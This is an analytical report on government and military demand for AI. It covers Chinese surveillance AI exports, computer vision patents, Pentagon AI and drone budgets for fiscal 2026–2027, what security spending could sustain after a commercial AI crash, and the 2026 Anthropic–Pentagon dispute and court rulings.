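Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, so demand is not limited to autocracies. But mature democracies also tend to be richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, adjusting for distance and the size of each economy. On that basis, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference.

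Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years with more unrest. Their imports of other advanced goods did not follow this pattern, and neither did the imports of mature democracies. Foreign governments therefore seem to have bought the technology for some of the same reasons as Chinese prefectures.

The exports may be a result of police demand, since a large home market lets companies improve a product before selling it abroad. *AI-tocracy* found that companies that won a police contract after unrest were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similar places. But only about 1 percent of companies with such police contracts exported anything, so the finding depends on a few companies. The calculation gave more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, which may explain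 why the estimated increase is larger than the overall export rate. China also subsidized AI companies in other ways, so their success abroad can't all be attributed to police demand.

The trade figures count deals that companies announced. Beraja and colleagues knew the value of only about 5 percent of them, and they included sales to private buyers because many of those sales were subcontracts for governments. American companies may also have avoided announcing sales to autocracies, although the comparisons between China and other exporters changed little when the United States was excluded.

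### From computer vision papers to surveillance patents

Unlike the Chinese studies, which follow suppliers after a purchase, *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traces academic research into patents. It covers more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the leading conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, along with more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. Nature published a later version of the study in 2025.

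The study counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, while the number cited only by other patents changed little.

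They also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025) on the published version, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Faces were the most commonly targeted body part. Some papers called people "objects", which could hide the technology's potential for surveillance.

A patent that mentions people does not establish that anyone used the invention for surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. This definition could cover a car that detects pedestrians to avoid hitting them. Applicants also often list possible uses to make their claims as broad as possible, and many inventions never become products. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) words the finding more cautiously, saying most of the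 patents "can be used" in surveillance.

The researchers reply that they relied on what authors and inventors wrote about their own work, so nobody can dismiss these uses as accidents. This is a fair answer to scientists who say they never imagined such uses, but it doesn't establish how often the uses occurred.

The counting method may also exaggerate the trend. A paper joins the surveillance group if even one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. If 20 percent of all patents contain one, a paper with a single citing patent has a 20 percent chance of joining the group, while a paper with five has a 67 percent chance. If later papers were cited by more patents, a larger share of them would join the group even if patents were no more likely to contain a listed word.

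CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used a narrower category in a study of papers from 2015 to 2019, counting only work on algorithms, such as face recognition, that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. It noted that companies often use these algorithms for harmless purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs.

Kalluri and colleagues make a good case that computer vision is largely about people, but their patent counts do not show who paid for the research or bought the products. Stores, carmakers and social media companies all want software that can recognize people, so commercial demand could explain the rise in surveillance patents. The rise would therefore be weak evidence for the influence of security agencies even if every patent had led to a working surveillance system.

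### Would the purchases survive a downturn?

Chinese agencies' face recognition contracts increased steadily from 2013 to 2019. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also grew quickly in that period, just as DARPA funding and private investment rose together during the expert-systems boom. The increase in contracts is therefore not evidence that police would keep buying if private investment fell sharply.

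The link between unrest and purchases suggests one way surveillance demand could be countercyclical. If a recession leads to protests, local governments have a new reason to buy face recognition just as private customers are cutting back. *AI-tocracy* found that the link held after adjusting for local output and government revenue, so it does not depend on a strong local economy.

But a recession also reduces the revenue that pays for the purchases. Suppose it led an average prefecture to cut its public security contracts by 20 percent, or about a third of a contract per quarter. Unrest would have to triple to make up the loss by the weather-based estimate, or rise almost fivefold by the simpler one. Both figures extend the study's results beyond ordinary conditions, but they suggest that protests alone would rarely offset a surveillance company's losses from serious budget cuts. Even when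 they did, the extra demand from a single outbreak would fade after about a quarter.

Chinese local governments ran short of money after 2021, so the contract data don't cover the shortage. A good test would compare face recognition companies' earnings from city governments before and after it began. If those sales fell with local revenue, demand was procyclical in the market where police purchases had done most to encourage new software. Studying companies that moved into other kinds of AI at the same time would also show how far earlier police contracts had tied them to surveillance.

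The result might not apply to national agencies, such as an American border or immigration service, which do not depend on a city's revenue. A national government that can borrow easily could keep buying surveillance technology through a recession if its politicians wanted to.

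## How much are security agencies spending on AI now, and on what?

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Pentagon requested $112.5 billion for AI, command networks, and autonomous or remotely operated vehicles. About three quarters of that depended on a one-time bill that Congress had not passed by early December. The remaining roughly $27 billion is a better guide to ordinary yearly U.S. spending, and more than half of it is for vehicles. China and the European countries publish much less about their spending.

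### Why the totals disagree

The biggest disagreement is over what counts as AI. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, lists $2.2 billion for research on AI itself. Adding computing infrastructure, command networks and efforts to put AI into existing systems brings the total to $58.5 billion. Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles bring it to $112.5 billion, and defenses against other countries' drones bring it to $133.1 billion.

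A drone flown by a pilot on the ground may contain no AI. Even when software flies the drone, most of the price may be for the airframe, engine and explosives. A spending total that includes drones is therefore a better measure of how many machines the military wants than of how much AI research it supports.

Totals also depend on which stage of spending they count. The president requests money, Congress appropriates it, an agency obligates it by signing a contract, and the Treasury pays it out as the work is done. These stages can be far apart. In July 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon more than $150 billion in one-time funding. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the department had obligated only half of it almost a year later.

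Contract announcements usually give the most an agency could spend. Researchers at the Brookings Institution found that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose nearly thirteenfold between August 2022 and August 2023, from $355 million to nearly $4.6 billion, mostly because of the Pentagon. The money agencies had actually obligated rose less than threefold, from $261 million to $675 million. In 2025, the Army signed an agreement to buy up to $10 billion of software and services from Palantir over as long as ten years, but it does not have to buy that much.

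Published figures for the Pentagon's planned data centers and AI supercomputers, called the AI Arsenal or sovereign AI infrastructure, range from $4.2 billion to $46.0 billion. The lowest, from the military news site Defence Blog, covers only one procurement account. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported $29.5 billion, from budget documents that describe building secure data centers and filling them with processors. The highest, from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), is for the whole initiative and is meant to cover several years. The smaller figures are probably parts of it.

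The Pentagon's labels can also conflict. The Overview Book lists a total of $20.6 billion for defenses against drones, but the slides in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) list the same amount for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems". Anyone who combined the two documents could easily count some money twice and leave other money out.

Some spending is secret. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the only public explanation is that the money will accelerate disruptive capabilities. Public budget lines can be nearly as vague. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that about 70 percent of the one-time request would go to department-wide accounts, with little public information about what they would pay for.

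### The fiscal 2026 figure

The most widely quoted number for fiscal 2026 is the $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in the Pentagon's June 2025 budget request, the first to show autonomy as a separate category. About 90 percent of it was for vehicles: $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, about $0.7 billion for underwater vehicles and $0.2 billion for ground vehicles. Another $1.2 billion was for software to make different systems work together, and only $0.2 billion was for AI and automation technology itself.

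The $13.4 billion requested for autonomy is hard to trace into law because there is no public total for what Congress approved. Congress enacted $857.6 billion in regular defense money for the year, and the Pentagon planned to use another $151.5 billion in one-time money from a July 2025 law. Forecast International's *Navigating the Post-Shutdown Defense Budget Landscape* (2026) reports that the administration built the one-time money into its request without detailing how it would spend it, which caused confusion. The final spending law, passed in February 2026, added $8.5 billion to the base defense budget, so there is no sign of a general cut.

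Money approved for one purpose can also be spent on another. During the government shutdown in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon paid troops with unspent money from its research and shipbuilding accounts, according to Forecast International's *After the Shutdown* (2025). It also used some of the one-time funds that Congress had approved that summer.

### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, 44 percent more than the year before. Of this, $1.1 trillion was the base budget, which Congress appropriates every year. The other $350 billion was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that this was the second year in a row that the administration's request assumed such a bill would pass.

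The table shows the main AI and autonomy items in the request, in billions of dollars.

| Purpose | Total request | Known one-time part |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows | 6.8 | Unclear |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | Unclear |
| AI research and development | 2.2 | Unclear |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 |
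| Defenses against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 |

The first four rows add up to $57.3 billion, $1.2 billion less than the official total for AI and command networks. The Pentagon also requested $2.9 billion in one-time money for smaller AI projects, including the secret one. Some of that money may be in the rows marked "unclear".

Most of the growth in drone spending would have gone through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and buys autonomous systems for all the services. The group had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wanted to give it $54.6 billion in 2027, about 240 times as much. Only about $1 billion of that was in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion was one-time money for an initiative called Drone Dominance.

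Without Drone Dominance, the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems was $14.8 billion. If the category is the same as in the 2026 request, the amount requested grew by only about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 request also relied partly on one-time money. But it suggests that the Pentagon protected its existing drone programs in the base budget and left almost all of the expansion to a bill that might not pass.

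The plan for computing infrastructure was even more exposed, because its $4.2 billion procurement line had no money in the base budget and had received nothing in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon argued that its offices had been buying scattered clusters of processors as needed, which was inefficient and too expensive to continue. Government-owned data centers would replace the clusters, with some smaller computers in containers for use near the fighting. Even $46 billion is far less than what the largest technology companies spend on data centers in a year.

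### What Congress had done by December 2026

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a full defense budget for fiscal 2027. A stopgap law was funding the Pentagon at the previous year's level until December 11. Under such a law, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programs or raise production rates, and one-time money is not renewed. The Pentagon therefore could not use stopgap funds to start the new AI data centers unless Congress made an exception.

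The $350 billion bill had also stalled. CSIS reported in August that both chambers' budget plans allowed only $60 billion for defense through reconciliation, and that the Senate had postponed a vote on its version. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). By then, Democrats had won control of Congress, starting in January. Chris Coons, their leading defense appropriator in the Senate, called reconciliation "dead" and expected a final budget nearer $1 trillion, according to a Breaking Defense report reproduced on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page.

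Senate appropriators had meanwhile released a draft that moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the base budget. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the draft contains $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group and an additional $2 billion for the task force that defends against drones.

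If the $3 billion is on top of the base request, the group would get about $4 billion. That would be 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted, but about 18 times what the group had in 2026.

The committee preferred annual money, arguing that progress depends on steady and predictable increases, which cannot come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Companies put their own money into research and factories when they expect orders to continue, and the administration had moved the programs that need this assurance out of the annual budget. The committee especially criticized a request to start multiyear missile contracts with one-time money, calling it "at best, a contradiction in terms".

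The committee was defending its own power over annual spending, so it had a reason to dislike reconciliation. But its argument is consistent with Belenzon and Cioaca's findings on production contracts. It also applies to data centers, which need electricity, staff and replacement processors long after the first purchase.

The committee's total was almost the same as the administration's base request, so each program it moved into the base budget had to displace something else. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* had warned that fallback plans would force hard choices between high-end weapons and low-cost drones. In Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026), the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, accepted that some investments might have to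 wait until 2028.

Negotiations were still going on in the first week of December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate Republican leader John Thune took a procedural step on December 3 toward combining another stopgap with the annual defense policy bill. The package might also have included new munitions money in exchange for limits on offensive operations against Iran. The next day, *Quote of the Day* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee firmly opposed combining the bills.

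### How much does one-time money weaken the claim?

One-time money made up 24 percent of the Pentagon's whole request for 2027, but at least 76 percent of its request for AI and autonomous systems and 98 percent of its request for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The Pentagon described AI and drones as top priorities, but their funding was much less secure than the rest of the military's.

This seriously weakens the claim that demand is steady for the two largest items, the data centers and the mass purchase of drones. A company that hired engineers or built a factory in the spring of 2026 because of the $54.6 billion figure would have seen little return by December. Lt. Gen. Steven Marks, who works on the Pentagon's drone task force, told a conference in September that the task force's momentum would wane if it didn't get "something".

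The claim is stronger for smaller programs. About $27 billion of the AI and autonomy request did not depend on Drone Dominance or the infrastructure plan, and at most about $3 billion of that was other one-time money. Senate appropriators wanted to expand the Autonomous Warfare Group even after the larger plan had failed. The 2025 one-time money also remains available through fiscal 2029, so the Pentagon can keep signing contracts with it when Congress is late with a budget. Slow spending looks bad to appropriators, but it makes contracting steadier than appropriations.

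None of these delays had much to do with the AI market. Reconciliation failed because of the elections, the Iran war and disputes over the total budget. This kind of demand is acyclical and volatile. It might arrive during a commercial downturn or disappear just before one, so a struggling company could not plan on it.

The Iran war is also evidence that war doesn't always raise demand for military AI. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, fuel and repairs. The war, which began in February 2026, drained those accounts. In June the White House requested $87.6 billion in emergency money, but none of it was specifically for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

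Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, so he stands to gain from a separate budget for it. But the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on his opinion of the product. A subscription is easier to cancel mid-year than a ship, so a war can help drone makers and hurt software companies at the same time.

A permanent organization could make demand steadier. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to combine the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines of January 7, 2027, for proposing a commander to the president and October 1, 2027, for reaching initial operating capability. The services were also to create careers in robotics.

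Congress has to authorize a new command of this kind, although the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate some existing powers to it in the meantime. Once the command exists, its officers will have a professional reason to request drone funding every year. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle had no such supporters in the Army when the agency canceled it in 1988.

### Autonomy

Security agencies spend far more on autonomous and remotely operated machines than on the software that controls them. Drone Dominance is the clearest example because the Pentagon published a spending breakdown.

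| Part of Drone Dominance | Request ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defenses against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying drones in contested areas | 13.5 |
| Software and controls for systems that work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 |

Excluding counter-drone defenses, about 11 percent of the money would have gone to software and controls. Software and AI items made up about 10 percent of the autonomy total in the 2026 request. A tenth may therefore be a reasonable first guess at the share of an American drone budget that goes directly to autonomy. That share would not include the software inside each drone, which the Pentagon buys as part of the machine.

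The supply money was for things like leased sites and thousands of standard containers. It might make drones much more useful in a war, but it would do little for AI research. A budget can therefore favor autonomy as a military capability without moving AI development much toward autonomy.

### Targeting

Project Maven is the best-known American program for targeting. It began by finding objects in drone video and has grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sensors on a single display and helps staff choose targets. In May 2024 Palantir, the main contractor, won a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

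The 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting information among different forces. That one-year sum exceeds Palantir's entire contract ceiling, but it covers two systems and presumably other companies' work. Maven has received money under several administrations and in strong and weak years for venture capital. It is the best evidence from any American AI program of lasting demand for targeting, although contract ceilings don't show how much the Pentagon spent each year.

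Spending on AI for targeting is probably much larger than the Maven budget line. Attack drones can carry their own target recognition software, and the $6.8 billion for adding AI to existing systems covers sensing and monitoring as well as business tasks. The public documents do not separate spending by these uses.

### Surveillance

Surveillance is the hardest capability to price, though it is central to the claim. The Pentagon has no budget category for surveillance AI. It requested $7.7 billion in one-time money for satellites that detect and track aircraft by radar, but most of that would pay for the satellites themselves, and the details are secret. A $500 million request for showcase AI projects included AI-written intelligence reports and projects on manufacturing and maintenance.

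Publicly visible spending is far higher on autonomy than on surveillance, partly because of secrecy. Intelligence agencies keep most of their budgets secret, and American immigration and border agencies received $70 billion in June 2026 without a public total for surveillance software. The gap also reflects the price of vehicles, since face recognition software covering a whole city can cost less than one large drone.

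### Office uses of language models

Military staff also use language models for office work, such as summarizing documents and writing drafts. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes for military and administrative tasks. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million employees access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini.

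The four contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million, less than a fifth of what the Pentagon requested for the software and controls in Drone Dominance. But the products have a very large number of users and are almost the same as those that companies buy. This kind of security demand supports general-purpose AI and gives developers little reason to change direction, apart from making their models work on secure networks.

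### China and Europe

China's armed forces publish some of their contract notices. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) found 343 AI contracts among notices from April to November 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, with much of its attention on intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. The estimate extrapolates from a small public sample and is six years old, so it can't support a comparison with American spending in 2026.

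CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three quarters were companies and other bodies that reported no state ownership. Chinese military demand therefore reaches well beyond the traditional arms makers, as American demand now does. A count of notices doesn't measure how much each supplier earned, and the largest or most sensitive contracts may never be published.

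European defense budgets have grown over the past few years, but there is no Europe-wide figure for spending on AI. The members of the European Union spent about €343 billion on defense in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency, which does not report AI separately. The British government promised in 2025 to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Its purpose resembles Maven's, and it is one of the few European programs for AI-assisted targeting with a published price.

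## What would security demand sustain if the present AI boom ended?

Security agencies could probably sustain much of the work on military drones and targeting software through a commercial crash, but they could not come close to replacing the money now spent on building data centers and training the largest general models. The military also uses those models, so a crash would weaken part of its own AI.

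### The market in late 2026

The boom was under strain in the fall of 2026, but investment was still rising. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for a large part of the boom through capital spending, much of it on data centers and the computers inside them. Their capital spending totaled more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027.

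Customers were still buying. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, though The Wall Street Journal reported that it had barely changed in two months. Anthropic's revenue passed $30 billion earlier in the year (Quartz, *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued*).

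Investors were less happy about the cost. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13 percent in one day in October. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was about $62 billion over the previous twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. In past recessions, companies with plenty of cash kept investing in research while others cut back. The largest technology companies are the obvious candidates to do so again, but they have been using up the cash they would need.

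### Halving commercial investment

If these four companies halved their capital spending from $730 billion, the midpoint of their 2026 forecast, they would spend $365 billion less a year. The table compares that drop with parts of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for AI and autonomy, most of which depended on one-time money that Congress had not approved.

| Part of the Pentagon's request | Amount ($ billions) | Share of the $365 billion gap |
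|---|---|---|
| Research on AI itself | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| AI and command networks, without the new data centers | 12.5 | 3.4% |
| AI and autonomy, without the new data centers or Drone Dominance | 27.3 | 7.5% |
| The whole AI and autonomy request | 112.5 | 31% |

Even these shares are too high, because the Pentagon had planned this spending before any crash. To fill the gap, it would have to find another $365 billion, a third of its base budget request.

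A 50 percent cut is not an extreme assumption, because it would still leave the four companies spending far more than in 2024, when Fitzgerald's figures imply they spent about $250 billion. Their investment would have to fall by 96 percent to match the $27.3 billion in the table.

Both figures in this comparison are rough. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter capital spending was outside its cloud business, and some of the cloud spending is not for AI. The security figure leaves out foreign governments and most intelligence agencies. Even if only half of the four companies' capital spending is for AI and actual security spending is twice $27.3 billion, security spending would still equal less than a third of the gap.

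The money would probably not disappear all at once. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, some for energy and inventory, and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet started. It could delay or renegotiate some of these, but its suppliers would then share the losses.

A crash would also leave a lot of equipment behind. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If companies had more computers than they could use, an agency could rent them cheaply for several years. If rental prices fell by half, the same research budget would buy twice as much computing. Security agencies could therefore sustain more research than the table suggests, although they still could not pay to build new data centers at the present rate.

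### The same calculation for military drones

Excluding Drone Dominance, the Pentagon requested $14.8 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Private investment in developing such systems is hard to estimate because totals for defense technology also include satellites, cybersecurity and much else. If investors put in $10 billion a year and then cut that in half, annual private investment would fall by $5 billion.

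The gap would be $5 billion, and the Pentagon could fill it by raising its spending by 34 percent, a large but conceivable increase. The extra $3 billion that Senate appropriators proposed for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would cover 60 percent of the gap. If investors had been putting in $20 billion, the gap would be $10 billion, still less than the Pentagon's existing program.

With no increase, total funding for military drones would fall by 20 percent in the $10 billion case. Funding for data centers and general AI would fall by 49 percent, counting the four companies' capital spending and the $12.5 billion in the table. Targeting software looks even safer than drones, because it has few private customers.

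Drones are also easier than general AI models to buy in smaller amounts. Half the money buys roughly half as many drones, and each still works. A general model has to be fully trained before anyone can use it, so a developer that loses half its money must settle for a less capable model or wait until computing gets cheaper.

This result applies to the capability, but many of the companies behind it might still fail. Lackey notes that defense technology companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars, even after record private investment. Many depend on investors who expect large government orders later. If those investors withdrew, established contractors could buy the start-ups' technology or hire their engineers, but some of the more experimental work would probably stop.

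### Would defense agencies take over basic research?

Basic research costs far less than data centers, so security agencies could more realistically rescue it. Vincent Carchidi, the Forecast International analyst who wrote the Nextgov commentary, thinks the agencies might end up "picking up the pieces" after a crash.

If commercial laboratories dismissed 1,000 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year to employ, including computing, employing them all would cost $500 million a year. That is less than a quarter of what the Pentagon requested for AI research in 2027, so money is not the main obstacle to Carchidi's forecast coming true.

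He doubts the American government's willingness more than its means. AI has fared better than most fields as federal support for science has declined, but the government might still neglect unfashionable methods. That would matter because he thinks researchers develop the techniques behind the next boom during downturns. China, India or the Gulf states might support those methods instead.

Carchidi's follow-up for Forecast International, *Is Dual-Use Tech Entering a High(er) Risk Period?*, tentatively suggests that officials may have come to see military research as less urgent, based on the diversion of $2.8 billion in shipbuilding and research money to troop pay during the 2025 shutdown. New purchasing rules would also let senior officials move money abruptly from a "faltering" program to a more promising one. Carchidi thinks this could prevent waste. After a crash, though, many AI programs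 might appear to be faltering.

History also offers little evidence that security demand would sustain AI through a commercial downturn. ARPA built up AI before the field had a commercial market that could collapse, and DARPA's AI spending outlasted the expert-systems market by only about a year.

Carchidi expects defense contractors to concentrate on problems that the best models can't yet solve, or can solve only 90 percent of the time. His example is a DARPA project at RTX BBN Technologies that combines language models with formal logic to interpret regulations more accurately. BBN was working on formal ways to represent knowledge for DARPA in 1978, so the agency has some record of returning to neglected methods.

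He also expects some contractors to stop calling their products AI and go back to terms such as "data analytics". Anyone tracking security demand by searching budgets for "AI" would then see a fall even if agencies were buying the same software.

### Would the government rescue a developer?

A government might save a developer directly if it thought losing the company would endanger national security. The United States has done something like this before. In 1971 Congress guaranteed up to $250 million in bank loans to Lockheed, a leading defense contractor that was in trouble partly because of a civilian airliner. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, using $8.9 billion in federal support, some of it from a program to make secure chips for the military.

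Lockheed is the closer precedent for AI because a commercial product put a military supplier at risk. A language model developer could fail for the same reason if consumers and companies stopped paying enough to cover its costs.

Officials already say the military can't do without AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have meant declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to supply its models. Threatening to compel a healthy company doesn't commit the government to saving a failing one, but a rescue would depend on the same belief that the government needs the product.

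The best argument against a rescue is that the government needs AI more than it needs any one supplier. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. OpenAI's finance chief had just suggested that the government might help guarantee the financing of AI infrastructure, then clarified that the company was not asking for this.

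Sacks's argument is persuasive if one developer fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker in a general crash, when the others might be in trouble too. Even then, a rescue would probably cost far less than the boom. The government could preserve a developer's models, key staff and enough computing power to keep working, without paying for another $365 billion of data centers.

### Military AI that relies on commercial models

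Much of the military's newest AI would be more exposed to a crash than its drones would be. Carchidi points out that companies developed generative AI mainly outside the Pentagon, which became much more interested in it after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Commercial customers and investors pay for most of the development of these models, and the Pentagon pays comparatively little to use them.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was to last two years, so it averaged at most $100 million a year. If a new model cost $5 billion a year to develop, the Pentagon would have to spend 50 times that much to fund it alone.

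A crash would not switch off the models agencies already had. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's Claude on a military system does not change or degrade on its own, and the company can't shut it down. But nobody can update it like ordinary software, so to improve it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one.

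An agency could keep summarizing documents with an old model for years. It would have more trouble in areas such as cybersecurity, where an opponent with a newer model might gain an advantage. Agencies could also adapt existing models to military tasks, which costs much less than training new ones, though the improvements would probably be smaller.

Commercial models are already linked to military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in a court record that say Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president. The reports don't establish what Claude did or whether the operation depended on it. But if targeting systems come to rely on such models, a steady budget for Maven won't fully protect those systems from a commercial slump.

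Drones depend less on the boom because the software for recognizing a vehicle or following a route can be small enough to run on board, and a contractor can train it without a giant data center. They still use commercial chips and methods, so a long slump would slow their development too.

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

If developers depended more on security customers, those customers might be able to demand more from them. Google's experience with Project Maven shows how little influence a small military contract can have on a rich company.

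In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on image recognition for Maven's drone video. That June the company told staff it would not renew the contract. It also published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The head of Google's cloud business reportedly told employees that the contract was worth $9 million, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of Alphabet's revenue that year. Leaked emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been about 0.2 percent of revenue.

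Google could easily afford to leave Project Maven. The Pentagon easily replaced the company with other suppliers, and the project became much larger. The withdrawal therefore affected Google's own work far more than what the military could buy.

Developers later became more willing to do military work. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate on national security. Anthropic loosened its terms to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

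These companies turned to the military while private investment was rising quickly, not because their markets had collapsed. The contracts were small beside their commercial business. For OpenAI, $100 million a year would be about 0.2 percent of its current revenue. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and the four developers with 2025 agreements, but a company can work closely with a customer without depending on its money.

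### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a developer could resist the military's terms. Anthropic had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

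Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict the company's purpose. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's behavior and that its leaders had questioned its use during a military operation. He said this raised concerns that the software might stop working when the military needed it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty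 in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of critical technology.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the Pentagon formally labeled it a supply chain risk in early March.

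Two federal courts have reached different conclusions, partly because they applied different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and she set aside a designation made under a law about sabotage by an adversary. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

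On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered deception and subversion, not a company openly enforcing limits on how customers could use its product.

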